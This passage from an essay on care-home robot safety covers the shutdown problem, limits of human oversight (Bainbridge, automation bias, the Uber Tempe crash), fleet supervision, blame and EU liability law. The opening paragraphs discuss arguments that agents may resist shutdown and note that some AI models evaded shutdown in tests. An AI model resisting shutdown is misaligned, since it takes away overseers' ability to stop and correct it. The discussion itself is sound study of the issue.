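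Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether the problem is as hard as these proposals assume. Thornley had proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects a better result from staying on will try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad's counterexample is a dog that generally prefers to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it if its owner asks. A robot might similarly prefer to finish its round unless told to stop. Some AI models have evaded shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to show that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe.

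Thorstad also argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances, and leaves open whether a machine should sometimes encourage its own shutdown, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out any incentive for a machine to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad's view seems right for a care robot. If the tray robot detects that its brakes are wearing out, it should ask a carer to take it out of service.

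Thorstad also complains that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making systems perform worse. How much that matters depends on the robot's job. A short wait before each delivery barely affects the tray robot's work and gives the resident a chance to say no, but the same wait would make a robot useless for catching a falling patient.

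## Do human overseers catch robots' errors?

Even if a robot obeys every order to stop, someone has to notice when to give that order. In the care home, this is usually a carer with other work to do. The manufacturer may count her as a safeguard without finding out how many of the robot's errors she would catch.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the work that automation leaves to people in process plants and cockpits. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators then have to handle rare and difficult cases, while automation takes away the practice they need to do so.

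An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who only monitors may lose this skill. Yet when she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the process has been doing. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

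This part of the argument matters more for a robot that lifts residents than for the tray robot, because steering a tray robot round a puddle takes little skill. If a lifting robot has done every transfer for a year, a carer may be out of practice when it stops halfway with a resident in its arms. The tray robot could erode carers' knowledge of the residents. A carer who no longer brings lunch may not notice that a resident has started to have trouble swallowing.

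Human overseers can struggle to stay attentive even when a robot is simple. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down readings without taking them in.

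The tray robot may make very few errors for a carer to notice. If it has one collision every four months, a carer on duty for a quarter of its deliveries can expect to be there for three collisions in four years.

If engineers installed a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, even an attentive operator cannot verify those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, although the engineers may have chosen the computer because they did not think human judgement was good enough.

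Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or having them practise on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The tray robot's collision with the walking frame takes 1.6 seconds, so by her reasoning it would require an automatic response.

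*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability. It argues that common remedies such as training, procedures and automation would rarely work if people could not adapt.

*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), which describes a team of robots that explored underground spaces, offers some evidence that human overseers catch robots' errors. The developers had planned for very little human involvement, but at their first field event the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported an object's type or location incorrectly. This was easier than watching for a rare collision, because the errors happened more than once and the supervisor could check the robots' reports. People may be much better at catching errors in information they are using than in a machine they are only watching.

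### Automation bias and overtrust

A carer who loses vigilance stops paying attention to the robot. Automation bias can affect her even when she is paying attention, because she gives the machine's output more weight than other evidence. She may miss a problem because no alarm has sounded, for instance by walking past a robot that is heading for a walking frame while the robot's green light is on. Or she may follow a wrong instruction, for instance by taking a tray to room 12 because that number is on the robot's screen, although the card on the tray is marked 21.

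Overtrust is reliance on a robot beyond what its actual reliability justifies. Skipping a check isn't always careless. Suppose the screen shows the right room 999 times in 1,000, and comparing it with the card takes 20 seconds. A carer would spend more than five and a half hours on checks for each mistake she caught. Most busy people would stop checking, and usually nothing would go wrong. But the time saved would not justify delivering the one wrong tray to a resident with a nut allergy.

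People who supervise robots also tend to wait for a visible sign of trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people with different levels of experience supervised a robot as it tried to cover an area on its own. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. Experts gave it more time and stepped in only when they detected inefficiency or failure. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.

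That patience is reasonable when a robot is stuck, but would be dangerous if the robot were moving towards a resident. It also doesn't help with the greasy sensor, which gives no visible sign of trouble.

### Following a robot through smoke

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported an experiment that used a staged fire to study overtrust in robots. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the conference room. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

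While the volunteers were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had used to come in.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in the main study followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide them badly. Robinette had expected that half to ignore it. Some participants in the wider experiment questioned the robot, but only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 3 of the 42 volunteers left through the marked exit. These three must have been among the 16 outside the main study, since everyone in the main study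 followed the robot.

The result is striking, but the groups were small. If all 13 people in a group follow a robot that has just performed badly, the true rate could be as low as about 79%, at 95% confidence. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. Nobody had asked them to look for errors, so the experiment shows how readily people follow a robot rather than how often a trained supervisor misses a fault.

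Still, it is a good reason to doubt that calmer tests predict how people will act in an emergency. Georgia Tech notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Care-home staff who are sceptical of the tray robot during training might follow it anyway when there is smoke in the corridor.

The researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* No robot can always work perfectly, and a robot can show only the malfunctions it detects. The tray robot isn't meant to guide anyone, so in a fire it should move out of the way and display no directions.

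### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle with an operator in the driver's seat struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

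The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, explains that the system kept changing its classification and restarted its tracking each time. The distances below assume a constant 40 miles per hour, the vehicle's speed shortly before impact.

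| Time before impact | Distance at 40 mph | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 100 m | The system detected Herzberg |
| 1.5 s | 27 m | It planned to swerve round her as if she were not moving |
| 1.2 s | 21 m | It recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | It alerted the operator, who grabbed the wheel |

Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. KPBS (2019) reported that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's computer was driving. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software failed to predict that somebody would cross outside a crosswalk.

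Uber was therefore relying on the operator for emergency braking. At 40 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, travels about 50 metres before stopping. To stop in time, the operator would have needed an alert about 2.8 seconds before the impact, so the alert that came 0.2 seconds before it was useless. She could have prevented the crash only by watching the road.

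She was looking down towards her phone instead. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. According to the NTSB, she had been operating the vehicle for about 19 minutes, well within Bainbridge's half-hour limit. That limit alone therefore does not explain her lapse, but it suggests that even a conscientious operator would have struggled over a whole shift.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against their complacency about automation. Fortune reported that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each vehicle from two to one less than five months before the crash, while its rival Cruise used two. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have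 begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

In 2019, Arizona prosecutors said they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

The Tempe operator had only one vehicle to watch. Companies that want to save on labour may give one person a whole fleet. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the share of an operator's time that the fleet takes up as

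$$\rho = N\,\frac{T_{\text{int}}}{T_{\text{auto}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of robots, $T_{\text{int}}$ is the time spent helping one robot and $T_{\text{auto}}$ is the time that robot runs. For ten robots learning to handle objects, the estimates range from 8.5% to 30.8%, depending on the task. They come from measurements of single robots rather than from a real fleet.

Suppose a company's remote supervisor looks after 20 tray robots in several care homes. Each robot needs help 1.5 times an hour for 2 minutes, so the supervisor gets 30 requests an hour and needs $20 \times 1.5 \times 2 = 60$ minutes to handle them. The supervisor can keep up without delays only if a request arrives exactly every two minutes and none takes longer than that to handle. If two requests arrive at once, one has to wait, and the supervisor has no spare time to catch up.

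In a queueing model, requests for help come at random, and each takes a varying amount of time, 2 minutes on average. Each robot runs for an average of 40 minutes before it needs help again.

| Robots per supervisor | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help | Robots stopped at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 1.3 min | 0.8 |
| 15 | 67% | 2.8 min | 1.6 |
| 20 | 84% | 5.6 min | 3.2 |
| 30 | 99% | 18.5 min | 10.2 |

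With 20 robots, the supervisor is busy only 84% of the time because a waiting robot makes no new requests. But about three robots are out of action at any moment, and one that has stopped in a resident's doorway may be delaying her lunch.

The model includes only errors that make a robot ask for help. With 20 robots, the supervisor has less than 10 minutes an hour, or about 29 seconds per robot, to look for errors that the robots have not detected. She is therefore very unlikely to be watching the right robot during the 1.6 seconds before it hits a walking frame.

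Deciding which robot to help first also gets harder as fleets grow. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained software on the choices people made when managing only a few robots, then used it to choose for them in larger fleets. This could save a supervisor time, but the software may also learn her mistakes. If she tends to overlook robots that seem to be driving normally, it probably will too.

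A better display can also help. In the underground project, the supervisor's workload grew substantially with the size of the fleet. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* reports that small changes, including a display for checking that the robots had located themselves correctly at the start, drastically reduced the workload and gave the supervisor a better overview.

Robots can also create work for the people around them. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates delivery robots that share a hospital's work with human transporters. As the fleet grew from one robot to four, the daily staff time for support, which included loading, receiving, cleaning and recovering robots, rose from about 29 minutes to between 96 and 100, adjusted for hospital size. Every robot fleet tested also made more late deliveries than the human team alone. With two robots under one dispatch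 method, the share of urgent deliveries that were late rose by 0.82 percentage points.

These results come from a simulation, and most of the support was not safety oversight. But they show why a care home should not assume that four robots need only slightly more attention than one.

### What do care staff want?

Many people who work in healthcare want to keep human oversight. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 298 people who reported healthcare experience or affiliation, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched short videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or help people walk. They then rated each robot and could answer open questions about its risks and ethics.

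Participants liked the robots overall. On a seven-point scale, delivery robots got average overall ratings of 5.8 in the American group and 6.2 in the Mexican and Chilean group. Robots that help patients into bed got 5.5 and 6.1. Participants were less sure that they would use the robots themselves. For delivery robots, the averages on that question were 4.9 and 3.7.

In the open answers, participants often said that robots should support caregivers rather than replace them, and that caregivers should remain responsible for decisions about patients' health. One wrote that "human oversight should always be maintained" so that staff could intervene. Another worried that staff would rely too much on a robot that takes vital signs and miss clinical signs that call for human judgement.

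One participant pointed out that a robot that helps a patient into bed "still has to be watched", so the caregiver can't do other work. If a caregiver can bring a lunch in three minutes but has to watch the tray robot for four, she loses a minute. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study with a similar result, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

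Another participant asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if a robot malfunctioned while moving a patient. The participant called for "crystal clear accountability and failsafes" because one error could cause a serious injury.

Londoño and colleagues do not say how many participants held each of these views. The survey measured opinions about videos, so it also can't show whether the participants would catch a real robot's errors. People who want humans to keep oversight of robots may overestimate their own ability to provide it.

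### When the nearest person takes the blame

That nurse may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, people unfairly blame the nearest human for a system that she barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, there is nobody they can fairly blame.

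Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, an indicator light made an open valve appear closed. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. In both cases, much of the blame fell on the human operators.

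Tempe fits this pattern only partly. The operator had a working brake pedal and steering wheel, and nothing stopped her from looking at the road, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for not doing so. But Uber had disabled the emergency braking, removed the second safety driver and relied on a person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Prosecutors charged only the operator, which is good evidence for Elish's point even if the operator deserved some of the blame.

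An agency nurse on her first day in the care home would have a much better excuse if the manager had named her as the tray robot's supervisor but nobody had told her about the greasy sensor. She couldn't be expected to prevent the collision, even though her name would still be on the duty sheet.

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, makes a broader objection in his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies can therefore make matters worse by legitimising flawed algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

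Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on benefits or bail, but the argument also applies to robots. Suppose regulators would reject a tray robot that hits a resident once in every 10,000 deliveries. The manufacturer adds "Staff must supervise the robot at all times" to the manual, and the regulators approve the robot. Unless staff can prevent the collisions, the residents are no safer than before.

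The best reply is that oversight can be designed and tested like any other safeguard. *Physical AI*, for example, requires a supervisor to understand the system, get usable information, and have the authority and time to intervene. Green would probably accept much of this. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review the agency's case. His objection is strongest against rules that assume someone is monitoring the system.

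### Measuring whether oversight works

A record of uneventful deliveries is poor evidence that oversight works. If the robot makes 3 errors in 10,000 deliveries, a carer who never checks on it will be right not to intervene 99.97% of the time. *Physical AI* therefore recommends testing automatic fault detectors on representative faults, and human overseers should be tested the same way.

The care home could stage faults in an empty corridor with a dummy in a wheelchair, while the carers do their normal work. Suppose they notice 60 out of 100 faults, press the stop button in 50 cases and stop the robot before it touches the dummy in 20. Their detection rate is 60%, but they prevent only 20% of the collisions. If the bumper and scanner would have prevented 15 of those 20 anyway, the carers' oversight prevented only five additional collisions.

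The home should also record how long the carers took to respond. An average can hide a few very slow responses, so it is more useful to know how often the carers responded in time.

Overseers can easily catch more errors by stopping the robot whenever it does anything unusual, so the measures in *Physical AI* include false stops per hour. They also include the number of interventions, the reasons for them and the minutes of operator time they take. For robot fleets, *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) divides the fleet's performance by the total human effort. This is a sensible way to compare fleets, but supervisors who miss errors also spend less effort, so poor supervision could improve a fleet's score. *Fleet-DAgger* also assumes that all supervisors act alike, although a tired supervisor may do much worse than a fresh one.

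Bainbridge warned against making computers fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Airports partly solve this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that it was a test. The care home could do the same with staged faults. But frequent tests would probably make the carers more alert than usual, so the results might overstate how well they catch faults after the tests end.

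Poor results should lead to changes in the robot or the carers' job. The home could give each carer shorter turns at watching or fewer robots to watch, or send a robot out only when somebody is free to accompany it. The manufacturer could slow the robot down or make it sound an alert earlier. If carers still catch too few errors in time, neither the home nor the manufacturer can count them as a safeguard, and the robot has to be safe enough without them. The results also protect the staff, because a manager can't fairly blame a carer for failing to prevent a real collision if trained carers with a normal workload prevent only one in five staged ones.

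## What do designers, manufacturers and users each owe?

A carer is only one safeguard, and other people decide much earlier how a robot will behave around residents. The Korean charters and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution left those people's duties voluntary. Lawmakers have since made many of these duties binding, although some of the main European rules did not yet apply in October 2026.

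### The laws and their dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The tray robot counts as machinery under the regulation because it has a drive system and linked moving parts.

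The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers compensation for people injured by defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Robots sold earlier remain under a 1985 directive.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that performs a safety function in certain products. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as those that manage traffic infrastructure (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

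The same amendment exempted machinery from most of the high-risk rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a manufacturer could otherwise have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation for the same safety component. The European Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. EUROGIP cautions that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

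Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, on human oversight and users' duties, therefore won't directly bind the tray robot's manufacturer or the care home. They are still worth reading as the EU's most detailed account of what oversight requires.

### Designers

The law rarely mentions designers. Most are employees, so their employer has the legal duty and they have a professional one. But if a separate company writes the robot's software, the liability directive treats that company as a manufacturer.

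Designers have to plan for what people will really do with a robot. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must be safe when people use it as intended "or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". Under the liability directive, foreseeable misuse includes mistakes by a user who isn't concentrating and the typical behaviour of children. A visiting child may climb onto the tray robot for a ride, and a carer may hang a laundry bag over its scanner. The designer can't dismiss either as the user's fault. A warning label is not enough, because under the directive no warning can make an otherwise defective product safe.

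The safety people are entitled to expect also depends on the intended users. A robot sold to care homes therefore has to be safe around frail people, even if the same robot would be acceptable in a warehouse. A robot that relies on an internet connection may be defective if it becomes dangerous when the connection fails.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override the system or stop it in a safe state. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the user to carry out. A designer who chooses the second option should have evidence that the user's staff can carry them out.

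The Machinery Regulation sets a similar requirement for autonomous mobile machines in Annex III, its list of safety requirements. Where relevant, such a machine must let a supervisor receive information from it remotely, stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. It must alert the supervisor to dangers that call for intervention, and it must not operate while this supervisory function is inactive. For the tray robot, that could mean a tablet that a named carer has to keep switched on during lunch.

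Designers also have to document the robot's limits. The instructions must cover its intended use, the precautions to take and how to keep it safe throughout its life. If members of the public might use it, the essential safety information has to come on paper. For the tray robot, useful instructions would explain that steam can leave a film on the distance sensor, how often to clean the sensor, and what the robot does if nobody cleans it, because a shift leader who read only "Keep sensors clean" would not know how much depends on cleaning them.

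Machinery law mainly concerns injuries. BS 8611, a voluntary British guide that BSI revised in 2023, also covers "ethical hazards", such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot. For example, the carer who brings lunch in a care home may be the only person some residents talk to all morning. If a robot were to deliver the trays instead, the guide would prompt its designer to treat the residents' isolation as a hazard. A company that doesn't use BS 8611 would need another way to look for such harms.

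### Manufacturers and integrators

Before selling a robot in the EU, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, prepare technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the robot against the legal requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must keep the documents for at least ten years and give authorities the source code if they make a reasoned request and need the code to check compliance.

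Manufacturers can often do the assessment themselves, but an outside body has to take part if a safety function relies on machine learning with what the regulation calls self-evolving behaviour. This gives the tray robot's manufacturer a commercial reason to use a simple laser scanner, separate from the learned controller, for emergency stops.

Manufacturers usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. No harmonised standards for AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, according to EUROGIP, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that manufacturers must still assess risks using current technical standards, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

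Some robots may leave the production line without matching their certified design. The regulation therefore requires procedures that keep series production within the requirements, even when the process or a part changes. Suppose a worn fixture in the factory leaves 2% of the robots with a badly calibrated distance sensor. If the manufacturer tests 20 robots chosen at random, it has a 33% chance of finding a faulty one ($1 - 0.98^{20}$), and it would need to test about 150 for a 95% chance. Having a robot measure its distance to a fixed board takes about a minute, so the manufacturer should test every robot.

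Manufacturers' duties are weaker after sale. The European Parliament and Council require them to test samples of machines already on the market only "when deemed appropriate" given the risks, and to keep a register of complaints only "if necessary". The AI Act is stricter, requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. It would be sensible for the Commission to extend this requirement to machinery, since a manufacturer may otherwise learn of a fault only when an injured person makes a legal claim.

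A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robot doesn't comply must immediately correct it, withdraw unsold robots from the market or recall those that customers already have. If the robot is dangerous, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities in every member state where it sold the robot.

An integrator combines machines from different suppliers, for example by mounting one company's arm on another's mobile base. If the arm can't do a specific job alone, it legally counts as partly completed machinery, and its maker must give the integrator assembly instructions and a declaration of which requirements the arm meets. The integrator is the manufacturer of the finished robot and has to assess it as a whole, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, for instance if the arm is heavy enough to tip the base over. If a robot comes from outside the EU, the importer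 has to check that the manufacturer has done the assessment and paperwork.

Since November 2023, South Korea has allowed outdoor mobile robots on pavements if they have a separate certificate, and their operators must have insurance. The scheme covers robots of up to 500 kilograms and 15 kilometres per hour. A robot at those limits has about 4,300 joules of kinetic energy, several times that of a running adult, so it makes sense to test it before it travels among pedestrians.

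Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to AI more broadly. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for instance in healthcare or transport, must manage its risks, protect users, keep records and arrange human supervision. A robot that only brings lunch would probably not count as high-impact, but one that gives out medication might. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, is unlikely to make a large manufacturer change its design.

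### The Figure AI lawsuit

These duties depend on employees being able to report a danger without losing their jobs. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot manufacturer Figure AI, claims that the company fired him for reporting safety risks. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025.

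Gruendel alleges that he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Gruendel also says, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors and alleges that the company "gutted" it in the same month it closed a large investment round. He says the company dismissed him that September, days after he raised safety concerns, and cited a vague change in business direction.

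*'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a post on a personal blog, reports a further allegation that Figure gave up on certifying its robot's emergency stop. A blog is a weak source, and the allegation is one side's claim in a lawsuit.

Figure AI denies the allegations. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will show in court that his claims are false. He has asked for a jury trial and damages. No court had tested either account when the press reported the case in November 2025.

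Even if the claim about skull fractures is true, it doesn't show that the company acted wrongly, because many industrial robots are strong enough to kill but work safely behind fences. It would matter more if the company had weakened its safety plan while preparing to sell the robots for home use, as Gruendel alleges.

The dispute shows why a safety engineer shouldn't report only to the people who want to ship the product. A manufacturer could let its head of safety halt a release and take disagreements straight to the board. It could also keep a dated record of every warning and the response to it, which would protect an engineer who was right, or the company if her complaints were unfounded. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects employees who report breaches of product-safety law.

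### Users and the organisations they work for

The Machinery Regulation gives the care home hardly any duties. Its rules are for manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors, and it leaves the protection of people during use to each member state.

European workplace law fills part of the gap. Employers must choose suitable equipment, maintain it and train the people who use it. Under a 1989 directive, workers must use machines correctly, must not arbitrarily disconnect or change safety devices, and must report serious dangers immediately. Under the same directive, workers' duties do not reduce the employer's responsibility. But these rules were written to protect workers, so residents have to rely mainly on national care and negligence law.

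Article 26 of the AI Act is more specific. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system and suspend its use if it may be dangerous
- report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
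- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work

For the care home, this would mean naming a trained carer for each shift and letting her take the robot out of service, even if lunch is late. An agency nurse who has never seen the robot would not qualify.

Since the 2026 amendment, it is uncertain whether care homes will ever have these duties for a robot like this. According to EUROGIP, the Commission has to carry over the technical requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation. Article 14 would count as a technical requirement, but Article 26 is about how organisations behave, and the Machinery Regulation has no obvious place for it. The home could adopt these duties voluntarily, and its insurer might well insist on them.

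Users also have to stay within the robot's intended use. If the home fits a longer arm and then has to add stabilisers to stop the robot falling over, it has probably made a "substantial modification" in the legal sense. Under the liability directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as the manufacturer of the modified version.

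### One collision and several mistakes

Suppose the factory calibrates a tray robot's scanner wrongly, so that its readings are all 0.7 metres too long. The robot also has a camera that estimates distances, and an alarm sounds whenever the two readings differ by more than 0.3 metres. The designer has given the alarm a mute button, which silences it until somebody restarts the robot. Nobody at the home has told the staff what the alarm means. It sounds on eleven trips one morning, upsetting several residents, and a nurse mutes it.

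At noon, a resident is standing in the corridor. The safety function should slow the robot to 0.25 metres per second when she is 104 centimetres away and stop it at 71 centimetres. Because of the wrong calibration, the robot slows down when she is 34 centimetres away and receives the stop command at 1 centimetre. It travels another 2.5 centimetres before the brakes act, so it hits her at 0.25 metres per second. She falls and breaks her hip.

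| Who | What they owed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A check that each scanner measures correctly | Sold a robot with a wrongly calibrated scanner |
| Designer | A warning that stays on while the danger lasts | Let users silence it and keep driving |
| Home's management | Training, and a way to report faults | Never explained the alarm |
| Nurse | Leaving safety devices on and reporting faults | Muted the alarm and told nobody |

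People often silence an alarm that keeps going off, so the designer should have expected the nurse to do so. Annex III rules out letting operators change a safety function's settings where this could create a hazard. The designer could have let the nurse silence the sound for two minutes while the message stayed on the screen. A robot that stopped when its sensors disagreed and waited for a technician would have been safer still. The nurse did not modify the robot in the legal sense, because the designer had provided the button.

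The resident has a good claim for compensation under the new directive if the home bought the robot after the directive took effect. She has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose its calibration records and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the robot breaks mandatory safety requirements, including any requirement to log its operation. If the case is still too technically complex for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect was likely, that it was a likely cause of the harm, or both.

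The nurse's action does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the resident. The European Parliament and Council decided that a third party's contribution to the harm should not lower the compensation for a defective product. If another company supplied the miscalibrated scanner, the resident can claim the full amount from either company. Her own negligence could reduce her compensation, but standing in a corridor is not negligent.

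### Why the nurse may still get the blame

The directive settles who compensates the resident, but not whether the home dismisses the nurse, her professional regulator disciplines her, or a prosecutor charges her. Those decisions usually depend on personal fault, and hers is the easiest to find. The robot's log shows "alarm muted" at 9.40 under her name, while the calibration error is in a factory's records, possibly in another country, and the designer's decision may be in the minutes of a meeting held three years earlier.

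The home and the manufacturer may also benefit from blaming her. The home can present the accident as one employee's lapse. The manufacturer must still pay the resident, but it has a reason to emphasise the muted alarm because national law may let it recover part of the money from the home. A moral crumple zone can therefore form even under a law that compensates the victim well.

The accident would not have happened if the scanner had worked correctly and stopped the robot in time, if there had been no mute button, or if the nurse had taken the robot out of service. Asking whose mistake caused it therefore doesn't help to divide the blame. It is fairer to divide it by what each party knew and how easily each could have prevented the collision. The manufacturer could have done so with a one-minute test, and the designer with a few lines of code. The nurse would have had to work out what an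 unexplained alarm meant and find another way to deliver thirty lunches.

She would deserve more blame if the home had taught her that the alarm meant the robot could not judge distances, and she had muted it to save time. Even then, she would be responsible for her own decision, not for the calibration or the button. The home can protect her by asking the manufacturer for its records before interviewing her, and by not treating the last mistake as the only one.

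### Should the manufacturer pay even if nobody was careless?

Strict liability means that a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if the producer was not careless. In the directive, the European Parliament and Council call this the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern production fairly. The manufacturer profits from the robot, knows most about it and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. Suppose defects in a fleet of 10,000 robots injure 20 residents a year, at a cost of €50,000 each. The total of €1 million comes to €100 per robot, which a care home can pay much more easily than an injured resident can pay €50,000.

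Strict liability also gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to fix the defects. Suppose a redesign would prevent all 20 injuries for €600,000 a year. If residents had to prove carelessness and only a quarter succeeded, the manufacturer would pay €250,000 in compensation, so leaving the robot unchanged would save it money. If it had to compensate all 20, it would pay €1 million, so the redesign would save it €400,000.

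The argument is especially strong for learned controllers, because it may be impossible to show that anyone was careless when a neural network does something unexpected. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. It also remains liable for defects that arise after sale from updates or machine learning within its control. These rules close much of the financial side of Matthias's responsibility gap, but a resident's daughter who wants someone to explain what went wrong may receive only compensation.

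Opponents reply that strict liability can keep a robot off the market even if it would injure fewer residents than carers do. The manufacturer has to pay for every injury that a defect causes, while the home may have to pay for a carer's mistake only if the carer was negligent. The robot then looks more expensive than it really is, and the home may keep relying on carers even if the robot would be safer. Panasonic held back its vacuum cleaner for a similar reason. The objection has some force, but it is a reason to improve compensation for injuries caused by carers rather than to reduce it for injuries caused by robots.

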